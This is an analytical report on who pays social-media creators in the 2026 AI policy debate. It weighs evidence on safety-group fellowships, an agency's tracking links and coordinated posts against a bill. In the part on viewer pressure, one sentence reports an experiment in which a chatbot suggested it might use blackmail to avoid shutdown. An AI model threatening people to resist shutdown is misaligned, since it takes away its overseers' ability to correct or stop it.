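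Another fellow, an investigative journalist, was to make videos with The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. One of the main investigators of hidden payments belongs to the same network as some of the payers on the safety side. That connection is worth remembering, but it doesn't weaken evidence that others can check, such as an archived contract.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is an American nonprofit best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The evidence that CAIS supports creators comes mainly from Frame and includes few of the details that FLI publishes about its own programme.

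Before starting Frame, its founder ran creator events and campaigns with CAIS and other groups. One campaign reached more than 2.5 million views through five creators. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* doesn't say which group that campaign was for, or whether the five received money. It says that Veronica Hylak, a fellow with 35,000 YouTube subscribers, "secured a contract with CAIS" after the programme. Hylak is known for videos about people who develop delusions while using chatbots.

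The statement about Hylak's contract is credible, since Frame had helped to arrange such deals and had no obvious reason to invent one. But it does not meet the strict standard, because it comes from neither the payer nor the recipient. It also omits the sum, the work Hylak agreed to do and what viewers would be told. The contract could be for videos on Hylak's channel or for something that never appears there. It would be wrong to call Hylak's earlier videos sponsored by CAIS, because they came before the contract.

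### Plz Don't Kill Us

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, for a month-long residency called Plz Don't Kill Us. Aella, a writer, sex worker and data researcher, founded it with Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reported that residents lived there rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave.

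The videos could be about anything that wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". Before the residency began, Winsome Marketing described the plan as daily posts about the existential risk of AI, but when Transformer's reporter visited, the organisers were urging people to do "silly things". The most viewed video in the programme's feed was a joke about a friend texting her ex-boyfriend. Another resident had a hit with a video correcting exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, a message unlikely to hurt the AI industry.

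The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, paid part of the cost of the Berkeley creator residency. *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a post on Winsome Marketing's blog, says that MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had covered roughly 60% of the $800,000 fundraising goal. If the organisers raised and spent the full amount, the residency cost about $13,000 per creator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps donors decide where to give. Its first money came from Jaan Tallinn through another charity, but that doesn't show that his money reached the residency.

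The investor Marc Andreessen called the community behind the residency "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His firm backs the super PAC Leading the Future and had just finished running its own eight-week course for content creators. His description is only partly accurate, because two of the institutions that paid for the residency are known by name, though their donors may not be.

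When Transformer asked residents whether they were creating a fake grassroots movement, most shrugged. One resident, Camden, accepted that the residency met "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people like their work. That is a fair defence of paying artists, but it is less convincing for political messages, where audiences care whether an opinion spread because people held it or because someone paid to spread it.

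Residents can choose any topic, so this is a weak case of paid messaging. Still, the Transformer reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that argued against taking the risk of extinction seriously, though Fernandez said he would encourage residents to make one if they wanted to. Living for a month with people who are sure of something can change residents' minds even if nobody scripts their videos. Fernandez seemed aware of this, and said that organisers who don't try very hard to avoid "an indoctrination camp" will create one by accident.

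The organisers also hoped for long-term benefits. Keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI, said that it was valuable to have connections with large creators whom the programme had helped, because "if we ever need to call on them, then we can". If a fashion creator from the residency posted a video about an AI bill in 2028 as a favour to an organiser, the creator would not be paid for it, and viewers would see no label disclosing the month in Berkeley. Transformer has its own connection to this field, since its publisher runs a fellowship that trains journalists, but its reporting was unflattering.

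### Creators who turned offers down

ControlAI approached some creators who did not want to work with it. Brown said that it had contacted him about "collaborating", and that he looked into the group and disliked what he found. He then publicly criticised the SciShow episode. In the remarks that fromjason.xyz quotes, Brown mentions neither a fee nor a script, so they show that ControlAI contacted him but not what it wanted from him.

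In August and September 2026, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, the programmer Ben Awad and the channel House of El also disclosed offers they had refused. Such an offer is good evidence against a group if the message names the group and sets out what the creator must say or cite. If an agency's message doesn't name its client, the client could be anyone, including a company that wants to sell software. The fact that these three offers were about AI is not enough to attribute them to ControlAI or any other AI safety group.

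A refused offer also isn't evidence of what other creators agreed to. They may have negotiated to remove the conditions, or accepted a fee for a video they had already planned. Build American AI's offers are much better documented.

### Irreplaceable

Irreplaceable, a campaign group that launched on 28 August 2026, wants governments to pause AI and put it under public control. Veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org helped start it. The news site Protos reported in *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser would look after about a dozen campuses, seek political partners and run a "digital creator program".

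The job description confirms that the group planned to pay organisers. It doesn't show that any creator received money, since a creator programme could consist of volunteers who get briefings and video clips. Irreplaceable's privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but according to Protos, the group's public pages don't identify its donors.

Protos links the group to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose wealthy supporters fund much of AI safety. Part of the evidence is that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist, works for both Irreplaceable and CAIS. *Meet the Fellows*, which introduced Ornstein as a member of Frame's second round, provides stronger evidence. It says that Irreplaceable "originated from the Center for AI safety". Frame had no reason to embarrass either group, so this is probably true. But "originated from" could mean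 that CAIS paid for the campaign, lent it staff or only came up with the idea, so it is still an inference that CAIS currently pays for it.

The same announcement calls Irreplaceable a "grassroots movement". "Grassroots" was misleading for Build American AI's list of sign-ups, and it is doubtful here too. Students who walk out of class may be sincere, and many may never have heard of CAIS, but their organisers are paid salaries by donors the group hasn't named. Irreplaceable did at least advertise the jobs openly, so nobody had to uncover the payments.

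### Does a sponsor's script compromise the creator?

Most YouTube sponsors buy a short break in a video whose subject the channel has chosen. A tablet reviewer, for example, might spend a minute recommending a screen protector. fromjason.xyz argues that the SciShow episode was different because ControlAI financed a whole video about its own cause: "The video itself is the advertisement." The distinction is sound because viewers can skip an advertising break and still watch the review, but they can't separate the sponsor's message from an episode that consists of it.

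It is harder to tell whether a sponsor's involvement makes a video less accurate. The best evidence comes from the Rational Animations film, which ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, helped to write. In the discussion below *RA x ControlAI video*, viewers pointed out two mistakes. To support the claim that AI could learn any intellectual task, the film displayed a mathematical theorem that, roughly, a large enough neural network can approximate any function. Much simpler methods have the same property, so the theorem does little to show what an AI will actually learn. The film also claimed that the founders of every top AI company had warned of extinction. One viewer knew of no such warning from the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company.

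Rational Animations accepted both points, although the script's main author still disagreed about the theorem. The channel called the theorem error an honest mistake and said it had written the line about founders before DeepSeek became a leading company. Both mistakes made ControlAI's case look stronger than it was. That doesn't prove the sponsor introduced them, because a writer who already believed the argument could have made them alone. But ControlAI was unlikely to catch them, even over several rounds of feedback, because people seldom look for errors in a claim they agree with. An outside reviewer who doubted the conclusion would have been more useful.

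One commenter, who appeared to help run the forum, liked the film but regretted that it ended with an appeal to join a single organisation, ControlAI. The commenter feared that viewers would then trust ControlAI's other campaigns, and alleged that the group had once campaigned against deepfakes mainly to slow AI down, without being open about that aim. Rational Animations agreed that a general list of things to do would have aged better. The criticism deserves some weight because the commenter shares the film's worry about AI and had no wish to discredit it.

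Miotti defends the sponsorships by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public" and noting that people, himself included, now get much of their information from creators. This explains why a group with 8,000 views would pay for an audience, but not why it should help write the script. Build American AI could defend its lifestyle videos the same way. The better defence of the Rational Animations film is that the channel named its sponsor and described the sponsor's part in the writing. Viewers who knew this could decide how far to trust the film.

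Green defends the sponsored episode by saying that his viewers should hear a range of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of the AI companies' hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. His own doubts about extinction are good evidence that ControlAI's money didn't buy his opinion. They also make the episode slightly odd, because he leaned towards calling the group's central claim silly but still sent viewers to its campaign. The range of views is spread across two channels, so someone who watches only SciShow may never see the unsponsored interviews.

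The episode's wording is further, though ambiguous, evidence about how much control ControlAI had over the script. When Green read out the CAIS statement about the risk of extinction, he left out the word "extinction", which ControlAI's page, linked in the description, used three times. fromjason.xyz suspects that the omission was meant to worry viewers just enough to make them click, or that Green was embarrassed. It could equally mean that SciShow refused to repeat a claim it found too strong, in which case ControlAI had less say over the script than the critics assume. The essay is not always reliable. It denies that several Nobel laureates signed the CAIS statement, but Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won the prize in 2024, signed it.

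Grants and fellowships usually come without a script that a creator could object to, and the pressure comes from the hope of more money. A creator near the end of a one-year grant from FLI has a reason to put off a video arguing that people will probably keep control of AI. As with a long product deal, this effect would be very hard to prove.

Creators also face pressure from their viewers, whoever pays them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk and has advised Frame's fellows, told the audience in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found a detail deep in the research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video went on to reach 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

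## Tracing payment through tracking links

An agency that pays creators by the click has to know which creator sent each reader, so it gives every creator a separate link. Anyone can follow such a link and see the addresses it passes through. Model Republic did this for its investigation of over 80 creators on X, published on 16 November 2026. It made a good case that the links came from the agency Urban Legend and could earn the creators money, but the evidence about who hired the agency is much weaker.

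### How payment by the click works

A reader who clicks on one of these links notices only the article at the end, because the steps in between take almost no time:

1. The creator posts a short link, usually one made with the link-shortening service Bitly.
2. The short link sends the reader's browser to an intermediate address, in this case on a domain called mycreator.studio. The address contains a code for the creator and the campaign, so whoever runs the domain can record whose post the reader came from.
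3. The intermediate address forwards the browser to the landing page, such as an article or a petition. The landing page's own address may end in a tag that names the source of the visit.
4. The agency adds up the clicks under each code and pays the creator. If it pays for sign-ups instead, the landing page also has to report which visitors signed up.

Counting clicks is routine online, as Model Republic acknowledges, but websites can count their own visitors. If ControlAI tagged the link below a YouTube video, the tag would show only that the group wanted to know how many people came from that video, which it might also want to know about an unpaid recommendation. An outside company has much less reason to count clicks on somebody else's article unless money depends on the total.

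In *Influence for Good*, Nord (2023) interviewed Merrill Hersam, then Urban Legend's vice president of creator success. Hersam said that new creators tell the company what they care about in a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes, and afterwards see only campaigns it has approved them for. The brief for each campaign explains the issue, suggests talking points and describes the organisation sponsoring it. Creators write their own posts and can publish one within 30 seconds of opening the brief. Their pay depends on how many people then click, sign a petition or write to a lawmaker.

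If the company still works this way, the creators in Model Republic's investigation probably know who sponsored each campaign. Any of them could show who sponsored a campaign by publishing its brief, although that sponsor might be a group with undisclosed donors.

Hardly any creators have said what they earn. One did after Steven Crowder, a conservative commentator, attacked another conservative creator and pointed to 161 of the creator's posts on X that involved Urban Legend. theofficertatum replied in *Steven Crowder EXPOSED After Attacking My Income… The REAL Numbers Are SHOCKING!* that the company had paid $65,000 over roughly seven years. Dividing that sum by the 161 posts gives an average of about $400 a post. At an illustrative rate of 50 cents a click, a post would need about 800 clicks to earn that much. Actual earnings probably vary widely, since Hersam said that creators with small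 followings sometimes get more people to act than those with large ones. Neither the post count nor the $65,000 is specific to posts about AI.

### The agency and its clients

Two former members of Donald Trump's White House staff ran Urban Legend in early 2021. Ory Rinat, the chief executive, had been chief digital officer, and Sondra Clark, the president, had been director of marketing and campaigns. Axios' *Trump campaign enlisted influencer marketing firm* (2021) found in federal filings that Trump's re-election campaign had paid nearly $1.8 million in the second half of 2020 to Legendary Campaigns, which Clark described as Urban Legend's politically focused affiliate. The filings listed the purpose only as "online advertising". Clark and a company spokesperson did not answer questions about which influencers received the money or what they posted.

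Axios connected one creator with one client through the agency's pitch deck, which cited the influencer Rob Smith's work promoting a congressional scorecard for the conservative group Heritage Action. Axios then found two of Smith's tweets that fitted the campaign, and neither indicated that he had been paid. This evidence is unusually direct because the agency itself named the creator and the client to win business.

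Urban Legend requires its creators to follow all relevant disclosure rules, according to Axios. Those rules may rarely apply to their posts, since Hersam described Urban Legend as a marketing platform "for ideas, never products", and US law rarely requires a label on paid posts about policy.

### How Model Republic found the campaigns

Philip Dowdell, who wrote the investigation, looked for X posts whose short links passed through similar intermediate addresses. More than 8,000 posts had links that passed through mycreator.studio, and most of those posts had nothing to do with AI. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, which summarises the investigation, reports about 6,000 more posts with other identifiable campaign links. Creators also used the links on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Truth Social, but most of the activity seems to have been on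 X.

Dowdell treated each promoted page as a separate campaign and found at least two dozen about AI. They ran for more than a year, and the latest ended on 10 November, six days before the investigation appeared. The most common articles either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, or defended the administration's position on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Most of the others opposed regulation or supported the industry in some other way. Only three promoted articles were cautious about AI.

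Model Republic describes the articles as largely favourable to the AI industry. That description fits the defences of chip sales well, but not the attacks on two of the largest AI companies. Some of the campaigns may have been more about the culture war than AI policy, and their sponsors may have no connection with the industry.

The publication comes from The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog critical of AI companies. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* quotes Dowdell, a program manager there, accusing "deep-pocketed backers" of trying to "launder their opinions" through influencers and fake accounts. This stance is a reason to check how he interprets the campaigns, but it matters less for the links themselves, because he published his data and a sceptic can follow a working link to see where it goes.

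### Whether the links belong to Urban Legend

Part of the evidence involves an older domain, exc.to, which WIRED reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used in its campaigns. Model Republic found that exc.to links were already sending readers through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who used such links had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend.

The tags on the landing pages also point to Urban Legend. Many mycreator.studio links lead to an address that gives "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Some also list another source, but none lists another source without Urban Legend.

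Anyone who makes a link can write whatever they like in its tag, but a prankster is unlikely to have tagged so many links. It is more plausible that mycreator.studio belongs to a software company that serves several agencies, in which case some of the 8,000 posts would have come from Urban Legend's competitors. Some tags should then name only a competitor, but Model Republic found none that did. Links without tags can't help settle the question.

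A change in the links after Model Republic's inquiry further strengthens the connection. According to Cybernews, a new redirect domain appeared after The Midas Project sent Urban Legend its findings, and creators' new links went through it the next day. The earlier domain, mycreator.studio, was registered in May 2021, and creators were still using it more than five years later. It is much more likely that whoever controlled the links had heard about the findings than that the timing was a coincidence.

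Cybernews writes that the company "tried to cover their tracks", but the timing doesn't establish that motive. An agency might want to keep its client list confidential, or to stop researchers from running up clicks that its clients would have to pay for. All these explanations assume that Urban Legend controlled the links, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether creators earned money from them

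Urban Legend's archived terms, which set out fees for creators based on clicks and other actions, date from December 2023. That is almost three years before the latest AI campaigns, and the company may have changed them since. But Axios described payment for results in 2021, as did Hersam in 2023, so this was the company's established practice.

Kaya Jones, a creator who shared over a hundred of the tracked links, some of them about AI, also advertised Urban Legend to followers. "Wanna be a paid influencer?" Jones asked in a post on X, next to a referral link for signing up with the company. Model Republic takes this as confirmation of the relationship between the company and its creators, which is fair because people rarely have a referral link for an agency they have no dealings with. However, the post doesn't show that Jones earned money from any particular link.

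The $65,000 is confirmed funding because the recipient, theofficertatum, acknowledged it, and it shows that Urban Legend has paid conservative creators for activity on their accounts. Payment for the AI posts is still an inference, but a tracking link is good evidence for it because it connects the financial arrangement to a particular post, whereas a bank transfer from an agency could be for anything the creator published that month.

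"Paid" is also slightly inaccurate for this kind of work, since some of the 8,000 posts may never have earned anything. A more exact description is that the creators posted links that could earn them money. Followers would probably still want to know that, since the creator had the same reason to recommend the article whether or not anyone clicked.

### Copied links and shared accounts

People can post a tracked link without taking part in a campaign. Suppose a paid creator posts a short link to an article about chip exports, and a follower copies the link into their own post. The follower's link also leads through mycreator.studio and carries the creator's code, so the creator, not the follower, earns the fee if anyone clicks on it. A researcher who searched only for the domain would find both posts and might accuse the follower of taking money.

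Another reader might click through to the article and copy the address from the browser. The copied address could include the "urban_legend" tag, but it would skip the intermediate address, so nobody would earn anything from it. A tag alone is therefore poor evidence of payment.

Comparing the codes would catch most of these mistakes. If five accounts post links with the same code, four of them probably copied it. An account with its own code, which no other account used earlier, almost certainly got it from the agency. Counting the links also helps, because copying could easily explain one link on a small account but can't reasonably explain the hundred or more that Jones shared. A creator who appears on the list because of a single article about AI deserves more benefit of the doubt than one who has promoted a dozen unrelated campaigns.

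The person who posts on an account may also not be its owner. In *Steven Crowder CALLS OUT Conservative Influencers*, theofficertatum asked whether Crowder had looked into who posted the material, which is a reasonable question because large accounts often have staff. Model Republic reports that the accounts sharing Urban Legend links until November 2024 included those of Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the FBI director. Unless it was copied from elsewhere, a link on such an account suggests that somebody with access to the account had an arrangement with the agency, but it doesn't establish that the owner wrote the post or received the fee.

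The same reply said others on Crowder's list had supposedly shared Urban Legend material more than a thousand times. If so, a few very active accounts may have produced much of the total, and many other creators may have taken part only occasionally.

### The articles behind the links

Some of the promoted articles were probably advertising too. The best evidence comes from the website Trending Politics, which filed four of the five articles it contributed to these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Those are the site's own categories, so somebody almost certainly paid for the four articles, but the categories don't show who.

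Upward News sells "native editorial advertisements", which are ads written to look like ordinary articles. It published an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. Unless the agency knew about the article beforehand, it would have had to learn of it, agree on a campaign with a client and set up the links in that time, so a prior arrangement is likely. But a client that had already hired Urban Legend to promote good news about chip sales could have chosen the article as soon as it appeared, without paying Upward News.

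Every policy editorial that Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published without a named author in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign. If the site had chosen its subjects independently, the agency's clients would presumably have promoted some editorials and ignored others. The complete overlap suggests that someone produced the editorials for the campaigns, though this evidence is much weaker if there were only a few of them. Model Republic also reports that the same account's other editorials were rated as largely AI-generated. This is weak evidence of payment, because detection tools make mistakes and many unpaid articles are also produced with little effort.

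None of the three sites responded to Model Republic's requests for comment.

An arrangement like this can mislead readers, who see a creator they trust recommending what looks like independent journalism when the same sponsor may have paid for both the recommendation and the article. Readers who opened one of the articles on Trending Politics might notice that it was sponsored, but people who saw only the post on X could not. Even readers who noticed would learn only that somebody had paid the website, and might still think the creator had found the article by chance.

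### Who hired the agency

Urban Legend works for many clients, and Model Republic found that its clients' campaigns sometimes contradict each other. Showing that a link belongs to the agency therefore reveals almost nothing about who paid for the campaign behind it.

Build American AI is the best-supported candidate for the client, because one labelled ad mentioned it. If the creator meant that the group had sponsored the post, the mention is an admission by the recipient, as Melissa Strahle's edited caption was. In that case, the group probably also sponsored other creators who posted tracked links to the same page, since two clients are unlikely to have paid separately to promote one article. The group also made offers to lifestyle creators through another agency, SM4, which makes it more believable that it would hire Urban Legend.

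The admission doesn't cover the rest of the two dozen campaigns. Build American AI had little reason to pay for some of them, such as those attacking OpenAI as "woke", because OpenAI's president helps fund its parent super PAC. One promoted page, "Woke AI Exposed", is on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit. Consumers' Research is a natural guess for who paid to promote the page, but a donor or an ally could have paid instead.

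Innovation Council Action is a dark-money group with links to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI. Model Republic connects it to several campaigns, partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group benefits when more people read his articles, but anyone who agreed with him, or a publisher that wanted more readers, could also have paid to promote them. His authorship is a good reason to ask the group whether it was a client, though confirming that it was would take something like a campaign brief that names the group. TechRadar notes that the investigators could not establish that either Innovation Council Action or Build American AI had financed every campaign.

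The published evidence about Nvidia mainly shows that it stood to gain from the campaigns. They promoted an interview with Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, and the company's letter on open-weights AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They also defended sales of its H200 chips to China. All of this helped Nvidia, but it helped others too. The Upward News article presented the chip sales as "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", a message that a group devoted to defending the president would also have wanted to promote. An investor with a large holding of Nvidia shares would have had a similar interest. If benefit were enough to identify a client, the three cautious articles would show that AI safety groups had hired Urban Legend, a conclusion that would be just as premature.

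Even a client's name may not reveal where the money came from. The Associated Press article *Right-wing influencers hyped anti-Ukraine videos made by a TV producer* reports that at least one creator acknowledged being paid to promote a video series called "Zelenskyy Unmasked". The producer, Ben Swann, had hired a digital marketing firm to publicise it. One of his companies had separately earned millions of dollars making Kremlin-friendly shows. Someone who traced the promotion to Swann would still have had to find out who funded it.

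### Replies and news coverage

Model Republic reports that Urban Legend declined to comment, while TechRadar reports that Urban Legend, Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond. Their silence is weak evidence, because an agency may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a company that had paid nobody might still prefer not to appear in the story.

Some news coverage was less careful than the investigation. The investigation came out four days after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, and the headlines focused on the company. Cybernews opened by stating that a couple of dark-money groups had paid all the influencers, but Model Republic had written only that payment was likely, and it had not identified a client for every campaign. The Cybernews article later says there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. TechRadar wrote that more than 80 influencers had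 allegedly promoted Nvidia's exports, but Model Republic's figure covers all the AI campaigns, including those that never mentioned Nvidia.

Both outlets also put the creators' combined following at about 14 million, but Cybernews applies that number to the creators who supported the chip exports, and TechRadar applies it to the participants in general. The total counts people once for each of the accounts they follow, and many followers never see a given post. Clicks would measure the campaigns' reach much better, but only the agency and perhaps its clients have that data.

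### What a search for links misses

Dowdell could find these campaigns because thousands of links passed through one recognisable domain. Creators who receive a year's grant or a flat fee for a video don't need such a link, so the same search would miss most payments by AI safety groups, as well as lifestyle videos like those for Build American AI. The small number of cautious articles in the Urban Legend data therefore can't show how often each side of the debate pays creators.

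Agencies could also make their links harder to trace. A link shortener can count clicks by itself, so an agency could give each creator a different short link straight to the article and still know whom to pay. An outsider following those links would find an ordinary news page, with no shared domain or tag to connect the creators.

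## What similar wording and close timing can show

Similar wording and close timing are often good evidence of coordination but usually weak evidence of payment. When a dozen accounts attack the same little-known bill within two days and repeat each other's phrases, some of them have probably read the same text. Someone may have paid them to use it, but it could also have come from a group chat, a party's press office or another account's public post. Accusers on both sides of the AI debate relied on such signs in 2026, and an admission later confirmed who was behind the posts in only one of the disputes below.

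### Why unpaid posts can look coordinated

Two people who write separately about the same bill will share some vocabulary, but they are much less likely to share a long phrase, an unusual metaphor or a spelling mistake. A shared mistake is especially revealing because an odd error usually has a single origin, whereas anyone can look up a correct fact.

Even when chance is ruled out, similar posts can have several explanations that don't involve payment. Parties, campaigns and think tanks routinely send their allies talking points for interviews and posts, and people who already agree may paste them word for word. Commentators who know each other also share links and drafts in private group chats, so one member's request to post about a bill can produce a burst of similar posts the same day. Others copy posts they see, as when a creator with nothing prepared on chip exports copies half of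 a post that is already doing well.

Close timing has innocent causes too. Journalists often get a story early under embargo, which means they promise not to publish it until an agreed time. People who helped with the story may also know the time, so articles and comments can appear within minutes of each other. More often, everyone is reacting to the same event. For example, people with opinions about chip exports will post about them the day after a president approves a sale of chips to China.

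### How much a coincidence should count

A sign of payment is only useful if it appears more often among paid posts than among unpaid ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if someone paid, divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody did. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the effect on an earlier opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

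Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards.

Suppose a creator reposts an advocacy group's announcement within ten minutes. The numbers in this example are invented. Before noticing the timing, a reporter thinks there is a 5% chance that the group paid the creator. A paid creator would repost that quickly 90% of the time. An unpaid supporter would do so 60% of the time, because supporters follow the group closely. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds of payment from 1/19 to 1.5/19, a probability of about 7%.

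Suppose the reporter instead finds a campaign code in the creator's link, like the codes Model Republic traced to Urban Legend. Suppose also that 90% of paid creators' links contain such a code, and that 1% of unpaid creators' links do, perhaps because those creators copied it from someone else. The likelihood ratio is then 90, which raises the odds of payment to about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%.

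Counting people gives the same results. Of 1,000 such creators, 50 took money and 950 did not. Among the paid creators, 45 reposted quickly, but so did 570 of the unpaid ones, so only 45 of the 615 quick reposters took money. The code also picks out 45 paid creators, but only nine or ten unpaid ones. Both signs are equally common among paid creators, so the results differ only because unpaid creators show one sign far more often than the other. Accusers tend to leave out how often unpaid creators show a sign when they say that some posts look just like a paid campaign.

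The starting probability also matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same invented ratios.

| Probability of payment beforehand | After quick reposting | After finding a campaign code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 5% | 7% | 83% |
| 30% | 39% | 97% |

A reporter should base the starting probability of sponsorship on a track record, such as how often the same accounts have taken money for similar posts. That record can't then count again as new evidence.

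Several weak signs can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a 5% probability to about 15%. But if all three have the same cause, such as a news alert that three colleagues read, they are little stronger as evidence than one sign.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a real case, and careful people will choose different ones. The calculation is still useful because doing it requires an accuser to estimate how often people would have behaved the same way without being paid.

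### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China on 14 January 2026. At 10:49 the next morning, Eastern time, the political consultant Brad Parscale wrote on X that Democrats were lying to House Republicans about the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review such exports. Six minutes later the economist Peter St Onge posted that the bill would strip Trump of control over chip exports. By Friday afternoon Model Republic had found similar attacks from 12 accounts, each with between 16,000 and 1.8 million followers. The bill had received little public attention since its introduction in December.

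Most of the similarities Model Republic counted are fairly ordinary. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", seven used some form of "strip" to describe the bill's effect on Trump's power, and four wrote that it would give Congress or the Democrats a veto. American politicians often talk about an AI race, and people who dislike a bill that lets Congress block exports will naturally call it a veto.

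Other similarities are harder to explain. Three accounts attributed the bill to "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden officials, although a Republican had introduced it. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two wrote "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. People rarely make that mistake when typing, but software can easily make it when reading text from an image.

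The typo appeared in Joey Mannarino's post at 2:35 on Thursday afternoon and in one by an account called Not Jerome Powell at 5:30. The 5:30 post also used the "Deep State" phrase, which had appeared in Ryan Fournier's post at 4:09. The two most specific matches therefore both involve Not Jerome Powell, which posted after the other two and could have copied from both. If it did, the matches would be much weaker evidence that all 12 accounts had received the same script. Copying wouldn't explain where Mannarino's typo came from, or why so many people became interested in an obscure bill on the same day.

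Counts like these also depend on how closely phrases must match to be counted together. Model Republic reports that three accounts referred to Trump's "constitutionally mandated authority". In the passages it quotes, one account uses those words and two others use the common expression "constitutional authority".

A common source is still very likely, but that doesn't show whether anyone paid for the posts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before reading the posts a reporter thinks it 20% likely that somebody paid for them, 40% likely that the accounts shared unpaid talking points, and 40% likely that they wrote independently. Suppose also that posts this similar would appear 30% of the time if the accounts had a common text, paid or unpaid, and 0.1% of the time if they did not. After the reporter reads the posts, the probabilities become about 0.2% for independent writing, 67%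 for unpaid talking points and 33% for payment. Payment is more likely than before only because independent writing has been nearly ruled out, and unpaid talking points are still twice as likely as payment.

The accounts' history is the best reason for a high starting probability of sponsorship. Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's, two of the larger accounts, had promoted the film *Homestead* in posts they acknowledged were part of a paid partnership. Influenceable, the agency behind the soda campaign, had also promoted the film, and it is a partner of Parscale's company, Campaign Nucleus. So some of the accounts take money for posts or do business with people who pay for them.

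Other links to Influenceable are weaker. Laura Loomer and Gentry Gevers had promoted another of its films, *Sound of Freedom*, and defended Ken Paxton, but many conservatives did both without being paid.

Wall Street Mav labelled its film posts but not its post about the bill. The missing label is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody paid for the bill post, because US consumer law requires a label on a paid film recommendation but generally not on a paid attack on a bill.

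The replies don't help much either. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her social media posts in general. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had received funding from entities with aligned political interests, which is compatible with her denial if the money was for something else. The accounts' silence when Model Republic asked for comment means very little, because it asked on a Friday night and published the next day, 17 January.

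The accounts also had good reasons to attack the bill without being paid. Trump's adviser David Sacks reposted Wall Street Mav's attack on Thursday with the single word "Correct", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the bill the same month. People who habitually defend Trump therefore had an argument and a signal from the White House that it was welcome. But Model Republic's later investigation of Urban Legend suggests that somebody was paying conservative creators to defend chip sales around the same time. This makes payment for the January posts more plausible, though a link with a campaign code in one of those posts would be much stronger evidence.

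The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* described overlapping phrases as "identical rants". The article calls Influenceable a reasonable guess for the organisation responsible, just before quoting Model Republic's warning that there may have been no organisation. It then says that it isn't clear which tech giant or country is "funding this operation", which assumes that someone paid.

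### The meme accounts

A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends to be someone else. In 2026 Lorenz and Johnston linked two anonymous accounts on X to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who warn about AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to be a man who had quit his job to spread such warnings. The two accounts argued with each other in public.

Timing was a large part of the evidence. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed incorporation papers, and at first posted ordinary jokes about dating. In October, around the time the group began campaigning publicly, the account switched to posting constantly about AI. "Jonathan Doomer" began posting about AI on the same day.

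The account's creation date is weak evidence. If an unrelated person had opened the account at a random time that year, there would have been about a 3% chance that they did so within ten days after the incorporation. But an investigator could have found it just as striking if the account had appeared shortly after Leading the Future's launch, its first advertisement or the start of Build American AI's campaign. The chance of the account opening within ten days after at least one of these four dates is about 11%.

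The shared starting day in October is much better evidence of a common operator. Suppose a common operator would have a 50% chance of starting both accounts on AI the same day, while two strangers who each picked a random day in a six-month period would match about once in 180 times. The likelihood ratio is then 90. These numbers are invented, and a big news story could have prompted two strangers to start on the same day, but the match would still be a striking coincidence for two accounts that kept arguing with each other.

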